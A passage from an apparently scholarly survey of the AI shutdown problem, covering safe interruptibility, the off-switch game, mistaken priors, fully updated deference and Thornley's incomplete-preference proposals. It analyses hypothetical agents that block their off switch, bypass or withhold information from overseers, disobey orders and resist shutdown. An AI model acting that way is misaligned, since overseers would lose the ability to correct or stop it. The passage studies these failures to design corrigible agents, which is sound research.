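*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that safe interruptibility works only if the state, the description of the world, leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. This slightly overstates the restriction on signals, since Orseau and Armstrong's trigger can respond to a signal that the agent observes. But the state must leave out what the signal does to the agent, and the change to Rainbow's records shows how easily that information can get back in.

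An agent in the real world is a program running on a machine, and both the machine and the button are part of the world it acts on. A capable agent may therefore learn that pressing the button will stop it from working. If it plans with that knowledge, it calculates the same expected utilities as the plain maximiser and chooses Block, even if nobody has ever interrupted it. Yudkowsky (2017) objects in *Interruptibility* that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an agent that foresees one. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep that code.

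Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans far ahead, but it models only its environment, and their definition treats interruptions as part of the agent. Their result therefore doesn't show how an agent that predicts interruptions would behave. Utility indifference is less vulnerable to this problem because the agent includes the compensation in its plans, so the method works even when the agent predicts that its shutdown button will be pressed.

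*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related impossibility result for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward in environments where they can tamper with that reward or shut down. No such reward satisfies, in every such environment, all five of the aims that Soares and colleagues set for a utility function. Q-learning avoids the incentive to resist shutdown only while shutdown counts as an override of its actions, because it is then not maximising the reward it will actually receive. If shutdown is an ordinary event in the environment, Q-learning has the same incentive as any other maximiser.

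Recent policy work uses the word "interruptibility" differently, to mean mechanisms for stopping an agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop an agent and everything it has delegated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to build stop mechanisms that run outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. Such mechanisms could stop even an agent that models its own shutdown, but the agent would still have a reason to look for a way around them.

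## The off-switch game and deference from uncertainty

Utility indifference and safe interruptibility are both meant to produce an agent that neither gains nor loses when someone presses its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead want the agent to benefit from having a working switch, because it can learn what the overseer wants when the switch is pressed.

### The game

The agent is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel or running a program. The action is worth some amount U to the overseer. The overseer knows U but cannot write it down for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

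- Act at once. This bypasses the overseer, for example by disabling the button, and is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The overseer then lets the action go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

The agent and the overseer receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the game to incomplete preferences.)

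Deferring can beat both acting and switching off only if the overseer's decision depends on U. If the switch were instead pressed at random, and the action survived with probability p, deferring would be worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it could never beat the better of acting and switching off. An agent that treats the human's decision as a chance event has nothing to gain from a press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the indifference that Soares and colleagues obtained.

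### Why deferring pays

A rational overseer allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. An agent that defers to such a person collects every positive value of U and gets 0 in place of every negative one. Its incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first quantity is the expected benefit the agent would give up by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, both quantities are above zero and deferring is strictly better. This result is the main theorem of the off-switch game.

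Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

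Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### A worked example with an overseer who errs

Suppose finishing a task is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Shutdown is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 7.

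An overseer who errs with probability e sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a harmful one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This is more than 1 when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the agent should defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss. This limit on e falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident that finishing is good.

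| Probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 0.46 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.020 |

The limit in each row is the expected harm divided by the sum of expected harm and expected benefit. In the first row, it is 6 / (6 + 7).

### The test case

The four-action test case does not specify why the overseer presses the button, but the off-switch game requires a reason. Suppose finishing would be worth 10 half the time and −20 the other half, and the overseer presses the button exactly when finishing would do harm. The other figures stay the same.

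| Action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6 |
| Block | 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) + 0.1 × 2 − 1 | −3.8 |
| Press | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 | 1.8 |
| Prepare | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 | 7 |

Only the figure for Block differs from the plain maximiser's. Each press the plain maximiser prevents turns interrupted work into finished work worth 10, whereas each press this agent prevents leads to damage worth −20, so it leaves the button alone. It also prepares for shutdown because it uses the real probability of a press and counts what happens afterwards. The utility-indifferent agent and Q-learning fail to prepare.

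The harm doesn't have to be as large as 20. Block is the best action only if the agent thinks the work the overseer wants to stop is worth more than 7.

### The strongest case for it

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has a reason to keep its button working, whereas an indifferent agent would give up nothing to do so. In the worked example, a working button with a perfect overseer raises the uncertain agent's expected utility from 1 to 7, so the agent would give up as much as 6 to repair a broken button. It has no reason to switch itself off, since that is worth 0. Its expected utility also rises by 1.3 for every 0.1 drop in the overseer's error rate, which gives it a reason to explain its plans clearly.

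Designers don't need to write a shutdown utility or calculate compensation, because the agent's ordinary goal gives it an incentive to accept shutdown. Carey and Everitt state formal conditions under which such agents obey.

Thorstad uses the same idea against Thornley's theorems, which describe an agent deciding what to do about its button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may ask it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it finds in the street but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so the agent may now prefer to shut down.

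Suppose, in the worked example, that an overseer who errs 10% of the time asks the agent to stop. If the agent started with a 0.3 probability of harm, the request raises it, by Bayes' rule, to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The value of carrying on drops from 1 to about −14, so the agent stops. If the agent started with a probability of 0.05, the request raises it only to 0.32, carrying on is still worth about 0.4, and the agent continues. But if the possible harm were 100 instead of 20, the same request would lower the value of carrying on from 4.5 to about −25, even with the starting probability of 0.05. The argument is therefore strongest for the catastrophes that Thorstad has in mind, where even a small probability of harm outweighs the value of the task.

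A request to stop gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares what people want or its goal counts the harm behind the request as bad. If a robot values only the number of boxes it sorts, the request gives it no reason to think that sorting fewer would be better. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects catastrophe has to defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. That is a fair demand of an argument that catastrophe is likely, but it is less reassuring to a designer, who installs a shutdown button in case the agent turns out to be confused or unconcerned.

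### Human error

The theorem assumes that the overseer's decisions are a good guide to U and that the agent's uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the incentive to defer weakens if either condition fails.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to stop, so showing the child a big red off-switch would be irresponsible. They also derive a formula for an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

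Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the overseer becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, and a correction is a decision that overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because corrections are not random, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second term is what the agent would lose if they were random. If the agent is certain of U, the first term disappears, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is then optimal only if the overseer is fully rational.

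*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from a series of orders. The paper proves that the best such robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational, and otherwise gains by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, the robot's obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. The gain from disobeying was eventually larger when the human was more erratic, but it took longer to appear because erratic orders are weaker evidence of what the human wants.

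For ordinary orders, this is a reasonable result. A self-driving car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual mode by accident. Shutdown is different because its purpose is to protect people when the agent's judgement is wrong. Milli and colleagues make some allowance for this by saying that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now, though they want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey.

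The kind of error matters as well as the amount. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalises the result to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, including different error rates for good and harmful actions. Let f be the probability that the overseer stops a good action and m the probability that they allow a harmful one. In the worked example, deferring is worth 7(1 − f) − 6m, so it is better than acting when 7f + 6m is below 6.

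If f is zero, the agent does better by deferring for any m below 1. Even an overseer who misses nine harmful actions out of ten is worth deferring to, because stopping the tenth is a gain. False alarms give the agent a reason to bypass the overseer. At 95% confidence, the agent will not defer to someone who catches every harmful action but also stops more than about 10.5% of the good ones. People in charge of a powerful system would probably want to press the button whenever they were in doubt, but doing so would give a confident agent less reason to let them.

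### A mistaken prior

The agent uses its own estimates to decide whether to defer, and they may be wrong. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −20. The true probability of +10 is 0.7, but the agent estimates it at 0.95, and the overseer errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 8.45, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 1 and deferring 5.7.

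*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* gives a more extreme case. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns a human's goal while working towards it. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is above 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human says.

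There is a 5% chance that the agent is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. The expected loss is therefore 2.5, while the human can gain at most 2 from the game. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty agent is uncertain about θ, as the theory requires, but it is certain of the formula that contains θ, so it sees no reason to follow the instruction.

The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the reward are correct, so it does not apply to this agent. The paper argues that a shutdown button should work when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on a flawless prior and reward function. It shows that the human can do better if the agent is hard-coded to obey a shutdown instruction. The human orders the safe action and then shutdown, which yields 1 if the agent works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.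 But a faulty agent will avoid the states in which the instruction works if it can find a route around them. The paper recommends a small, verified shutdown module that the agent has no incentive to remove, but removing that incentive is the problem that utility indifference was meant to solve.

Milli and colleagues had already proposed ways to limit the damage from a wrong model. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some features the human cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the robot that followed every order. They therefore advise designers to err toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

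"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also suggests a trial period. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in the paper's simulation, and checks whether its model of human preferences can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots whose models were missing features.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* replies that the check can miss other faults. Suppose an agent cannot distinguish between a good action and a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it means to perform either. During the trial period, it sees the human order what looks like the action it would have chosen, so it concludes that its model is accurate. It then starts choosing for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

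### Learning until deference stops paying

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may lose its reason to defer. A press is useful because it reduces the agent's uncertainty, but learning about the overseer's preferences also reduces that uncertainty, which leaves less for a press to resolve. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent in the first row of the table above tolerates an error rate of 0.46. Once it has learned enough to reach the third row, it tolerates only 0.02.

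With a perfect overseer, the incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as the agent grows more confident, but never becomes negative. When the incentive is small, even a minor drawback to deferring can outweigh it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that the theorem assumes getting human feedback doesn't reduce utility, and credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the result depends on this assumption. In the worked example, with a perfect overseer, an agent at 70% confidence would accept any delay that reduced utility by less than 6. At 99% confidence, the limit would be 0.2.

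Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent has other ways to learn, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. At 70% confidence, deferring to an overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 5.7. If the agent could run its own free test that erred only 5% of the time, relying on the test would be worth 6.35, so the agent would have a reason to prevent anyone from interrupting the test.

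Contrary to one reply, an agent that has learned what people want can still harm them by going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even an agent that knows exactly what the human values may lack some fact about the world that the human has. The agent also can't tell from the inside whether it has learned the right preferences or become confident in the wrong ones. If its model is missing something important, more evidence may make it more confident without making it right.

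Designers could keep the agent uncertain by making it distrust what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation with an agent that received a noisy observation of the human's preferences. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

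### Private information

In the original game, the overseer is assumed to know everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an agent may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The agent writes deletion code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

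| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always defers, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The pair can do better if the agent runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. The human can infer from the question that the code is new-style. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

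Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the agent runs one type of code without asking under the best joint strategy, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also show that the agent may defer less when it has less information itself, or when it gains a limited means of communicating with the human.

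They also find that if the human doesn't consider what the agent's decision to ask implies, giving the human more information can lower the payoff. The agent may then have a reason to keep the human less informed.

In the examples where the agent bypasses the human, this is best for the human by the game's own measure, so it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues reply that the measure may not capture everything people care about, in which case an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a concern. They also find that always deferring is among the best strategies when the agent knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or when it can tell the human everything it has observed. The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that is much faster than its overseer and has access to more data.

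### Agents that avoid information

Neth raises a more basic doubt about whether the agent would want the information that a press of the off switch provides. The case for deferring resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It shows that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse, provided the agent is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability theory.

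Designers might have reasons to build agents that don't meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities when it has too little data for exact ones may do the same. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity themselves and may want their agents to be too.

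An agent that maximises expected utility may still doubt its own updating. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth argues that if an agent assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. This doesn't show that such situations are common. A small doubt can outweigh the benefit of asking only when that benefit is also small, as it is for a confident agent.

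The same is true of Neth's other objection, that the agent may misread the overseer. Rob might mishear Alice with probability n, taking her yes for a no or her no for a yes. When Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26n, which is better than booking at once unless n is above about 0.31. When Rob thinks it is worth between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41n, and Rob books without asking if n is above about 0.012.

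## Incomplete preferences over how long to run

Under utility indifference, the agent still prefers finished work to interrupted work, and the design compensates it when the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley instead proposes an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one, however well either goes. Ordinary expected-utility theory cannot describe such an agent, because it assumes that an agent can rank any two options or treat them as exactly equal.

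### Indifference and preferential gaps

Someone choosing between two identical cups of coffee is indifferent, and a one-cent discount on either cup would settle the choice. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music may also have no preference, but an extra ten dollars a year for lawyers would probably not settle that choice. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap. Any improvement to one option, however small, breaks indifference, but a small improvement need not close a gap. An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain at least one gap.

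Utility indifference makes an agent value carrying on and shutting down equally. Any change in the value of either option breaks this tie, so the method has to keep adjusting its compensation. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a gap between the options, meaning that it prefers neither but doesn't value them equally, and this gap can survive such changes without any adjustment.

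### Thornley's three theorems

The First Theorem in Thornley's 2024 paper concerns the same choice as the test case, but without Prepare or any penalty for interfering. It states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. In the conditions, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

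- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two lotteries that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
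- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

The theorem gives no reason to expect tampering from an agent that has no preference about whether the button is pressed. The Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare if their preferences are complete. Under Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, an agent with no preference between two options is indifferent between them, and improving either option creates a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short or long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory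 and at most one long one, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs, and each preference could give it a reason to influence the button.

The Third Theorem addresses the hope that the agent would have to give up too much for tampering to be worthwhile. It keeps the same three conditions and adds Pareto Indifference, which means that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed. The agent must also be patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now for more later. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. It is also indifferent between discovering 50 facts and then shutting down, and discovering 50 facts, working one more step without result and then shutting down. By transitivity, it would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown after the first step and discover 101 in the second, and a more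 patient agent would give up more.

To be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone, designers must make it violate at least one of the conditions. Most are hard to give up. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead. Designers could train an agent to avoid tampering, but Thornley argues that nobody could tell whether it had learned to avoid tampering in general or only the tricks used in training. Impatience makes an agent less willing to make sacrifices to interfere with the button, but also less useful. Armstrong's compensation violates Option Set Independence, but has the faults described earlier. Thorstad notes that decision theorists dispute whether rationality requires several of the conditions, but a designer needs to know which ones a competent agent will actually satisfy.

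The 2024 paper found no condition that designers could clearly drop, and mentioned incomplete preferences only as work in progress. Completeness is still the natural condition to drop. Without it, an agent can have the many preferences among trajectories of the same length that it needs to be useful, while lacking the preferences between trajectories of different lengths that would give it a reason to influence the button.

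### From POST to Neutrality

Thornley calls this combination Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and no preference between any two of different lengths.

Length here means the time until the shutdown signal arrives, so a broken robot that has not received the signal still counts as running. This gives a POST-agent a reason to look after itself. In one of the paper's examples, a trash-collecting robot knows that shutdown will come at the fifth step. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of collecting 4 units or being hit and collecting none, which averages 2. If it waits one step, it collects 3 for certain. It therefore waits, even though it would give up nothing to delay its own shutdown.

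Thornley argues that a capable agent in the real world never chooses between fixed lengths. This is a reply to the objection that a POST-agent would probably resist shutdown some of the time, since an agent picks at random between two options when it lacks a preference. Blocking the button may lower the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but early and late shutdown are both possible whether or not the agent blocks it. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability by ordinary updating. Lotteries that give nonzero probability to the same set of lengths are same-length lotteries, and the next step is to show that the agent has preferences only between these.

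The January 2026 version of the paper derives this from POST and three further conditions. The first, Negative Dominance, holds that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Together with POST, this rules out preferences between lotteries that have no length in common. For lotteries that share some lengths but not all, the proof also uses Acyclicity, which forbids circular preferences, and Non-Arbitrariness. Roughly, Non-Arbitrariness means that if the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it prefers a lottery that does better in most cases and worse in none. The abstract of the July 2026 revision states the same final result.

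In the following table, a money-making agent faces three equally likely states of the world. Each entry gives the amount earned and the length of the trajectory.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
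| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each lottery does better than the next in two states. In the remaining state, the two lotteries give different lengths, so the agent has no preference between their outcomes. If doing better in two states were enough for the agent to prefer A to B, it would also prefer B to C, and so on through F, which it would prefer to A. These preferences would be circular, so the agent can have no preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

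The next premise is that a competent agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not spend resources to change their probabilities. Suppose a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream a customer gets, and the customer has no preference among the flavours. Thornley argues that a sensible customer would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Training should encourage this behaviour, since a coffee-fetching robot that paid the barista extra to hand it a particular one of two identical cups would be wasting its user's money.

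Together, these premises imply Neutrality: the agent chooses one lottery over another if the first is at least as good at every possible length and better at some length. The agent therefore never gives anything up merely to make one length more likely than another. If resisting shutdown always uses resources that the agent could have put into its task, the agent never resists.

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which each option is better at a different length. Thornley's earlier statement of the proposal relied on a similar principle, Timestep Dominance. A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a post by the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, objected that someone who took only actions that would be worthwhile no matter when they died would never get to the store. Thornley replied that the principle doesn't forbid such trips, but agreed that the agent needs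 further principles to tell it when to accept an early loss for a later gain.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality+ supplies a rule for these choices. For each length, the agent calculates the expected utility of an action given that length. It then adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest sum:

value of X = u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + ...

Here X₁ is what the action leads to if the trajectory has the first length, and u₁ is the agent's utility function for trajectories of that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action. Leaving out these probabilities removes the agent's reason to influence them.

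The derivation requires the agent to follow the standard axioms of expected utility within each length, and it requires a common scale for comparing gains across lengths. Thornley obtains this scale from the agent's choices between lotteries that mix lengths, using an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. This works even though an agent with no preference between a short trajectory and a long one might seem unable to compare gains in them. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of a short trajectory or a long one. If the agent is indifferent between adding a dollar to the short trajectory and adding a dollar to the long one, the two gains have equal utility. Designers can choose the scale by training this indifference.

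The last two assumptions are Transitivity and a weak form of the independence axiom. The weak form says that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it stays indifferent when one replaces the other in a larger lottery.

### The test case

In the test case, the trajectory is short if the button is pressed and long if it isn't. Both lengths are possible whichever action the agent takes. As before, the figures include the loss from taking the action.

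| Action | Long trajectory (no press) | Short trajectory (press) | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Block | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Press | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Prepare | 9 | 5 | 7 |

Leave is better than Block and Press at both run lengths, so Neutrality alone rules out interfering with the button. Leave is better than Prepare when the run is long but worse when it is short, so Neutrality alone doesn't settle the choice between them. Under Neutrality+, the agent chooses Prepare.

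The same figures illustrate the proof. Suppose a lottery has an even chance of each length and is worth 8.5 if long and 4.5 if short. Prepare is better than this lottery at both lengths, so the agent prefers Prepare. Moving 1.8 from the short trajectory to the long one gives a second lottery, worth 10.3 if long and 2.7 if short. Because of the common scale, the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries. The second is better than Leave at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to Leave. By transitivity, the agent prefers Prepare to Leave.

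Equal weights are a choice made in training, and Thornley notes that designers can instead make the agent act as if it assigned any other fixed probabilities to the different lengths. For example, if an extra dollar in a short trajectory counts as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as if the short trajectory were half as likely as the long one. In the test case, the agent prepares only if the weight on the long trajectory is below 0.75, the same limit as for causal indifference.

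With equal weights, the agent gives Leave and Prepare the same values as the plain maximiser does, because the real probability of a press is also 0.5. It gives Block and Press different values from the maximiser's because it ignores their effect on that probability. Thornley counts this as an advantage over Armstrong's design, whose agents act as if certain they won't be shut down.

POST is also a fairly modest training requirement, because the agent can have almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length, as long as it doesn't value resisting shutdown for its own sake. Thornley therefore argues that designers need to get only POST right at the first attempt, and can correct the agent's other preferences later because it will let them shut it down. POST doesn't by itself make an agent obey a shutdown signal that it could ignore. In the discussion under *What's hard about the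 shutdown problem*, Thornley adds a separate training step in which the agent learns to prefer shutting down when the signal arrives.

### The likeness to causal indifference

Carey and Everitt's causal indifference gave sums of 12, 10, 10 and 14 in the test case, twice the values above. Both methods count the outcome with a press and the outcome without one, and neither counts the agent's influence on which happens. This similarity is an inference from the two definitions, and it holds only when a trajectory's length is not evidence about anything else that matters to the agent.

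Under causal indifference, the agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the button's position, whereas under Neutrality+ it considers what it should expect given that the trajectory turned out long or short. In the earlier example of the coin toss and the mechanical arm, causal indifference gives the agent no reason to build the arm. Under Neutrality+, as under the compensation formula, the arm raises the expected value of finished work from 5 to 10. With equal weights, this makes the arm worth 2.5 to the agent, which will build it if doing so sacrifices less value than that.

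Thornley accepts that his agents have this fault, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news, but expects it to do little harm. An agent can manage the news only if it can bind itself, or a machine it controls, before the news arrives, because once the coin has landed it no longer gains by resisting. The agent also loses some value by binding itself. In Thornley's example, a robot that resists shutdown after good news raises the expected value of the long trajectory from 2.5 to 3.33, so a loss of 1 is enough to deter the agent. The same loss would not deter the agent in the coin example, where the gain is larger.

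The paper adds that the agent will choose the easiest way to bind itself, and that people will probably notice because the agent won't try to hide it. Otherwise, the agent will probably arrange to shut itself down after any news except the very best. Thornley calls this fairly benign, and it is safer than resisting shutdown, but an agent that usually switches itself off does little work.

A related problem arises when survival is evidence of the agent's own power. In another of Thornley's examples, allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10. The agent expects 10 because surviving after resisting would show that it is powerful. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting, which averages 5 paperclips against 2 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a token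 effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort, which in his figures raises its chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects the agent to be less certain about people than about its own power, so surviving without resisting should be better news than surviving after resisting. Causal indifference avoids the problem because survival caused from outside is not evidence of the agent's power.

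Conditioning on length does better than causal indifference on Taylor's two examples, the bad bet and the bombs. As long as the button works, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ expects that nobody tried to press it in a long trajectory, so the agent doesn't buy a ticket that pays only if the button fails. For the same reason, it gives little weight to worlds where the button jams and people turn to bombs, so it has less reason to disarm the bombs in advance.

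The two proposals also differ in how designers would implement them. Causal indifference specifies what the agent should maximise, and the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict the effects of an outside intervention. POST comes with a training method, the DReST reward, which penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

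### Whether the gaps will last

A preference can be an input to an agent's decision procedure or a pattern in its behaviour. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* argues that safe shutdown requires incomplete preferences in the behavioural sense. The agent should give something up to get a better trajectory of the same length, but not to change the length. Designers can decide which preferences to build in and which rule turns them into choices, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will show the required gaps in preference.

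Thornley agrees with the first part of this argument and compares it to his Second Theorem. His answer to the rest depends on a hypothesis that several features of preference that occur together in humans will also occur together in machines. People who choose at random between two options usually won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If trained agents are the same, teaching them to choose randomly between run lengths will also make them unwilling to give anything up for a longer run. The later argument about bribing the barista gives a reason to expect this, but an agent could learn to choose randomly and still be willing to give something up.

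Another worry is that experience will lead an agent to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has a gap between each of these and B. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with, although neither trade went against its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. They picture such an agent as a group of parties who would all gain by making contracts with one another.

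Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that incomplete preferences need not lead an agent to follow a plan worse than another available to it. The agent can, for example, refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. But an agent that gave up A for B would then have to refuse A−, a slightly worse version of A, as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen calls this trammelling. After enough trades, an agent might act as if its preferences were complete, including a preference between long and short trajectories.

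Thornley replies that trammelling turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse existing preferences. In the test case, the agent already prefers Leave to Block. Trammelling could change this only if the agent first had to choose between a trajectory certain to be short and one certain to be long, and later came to think that both lengths were possible. A competent agent doesn't raise probabilities from zero in this way. Thornley described this argument as new and said he was not yet confident in it. The later derivation also supports it, because Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over same-length lotteries, so trammelling has no gaps to fill if all the agent's choices in deployment are between such lotteries.

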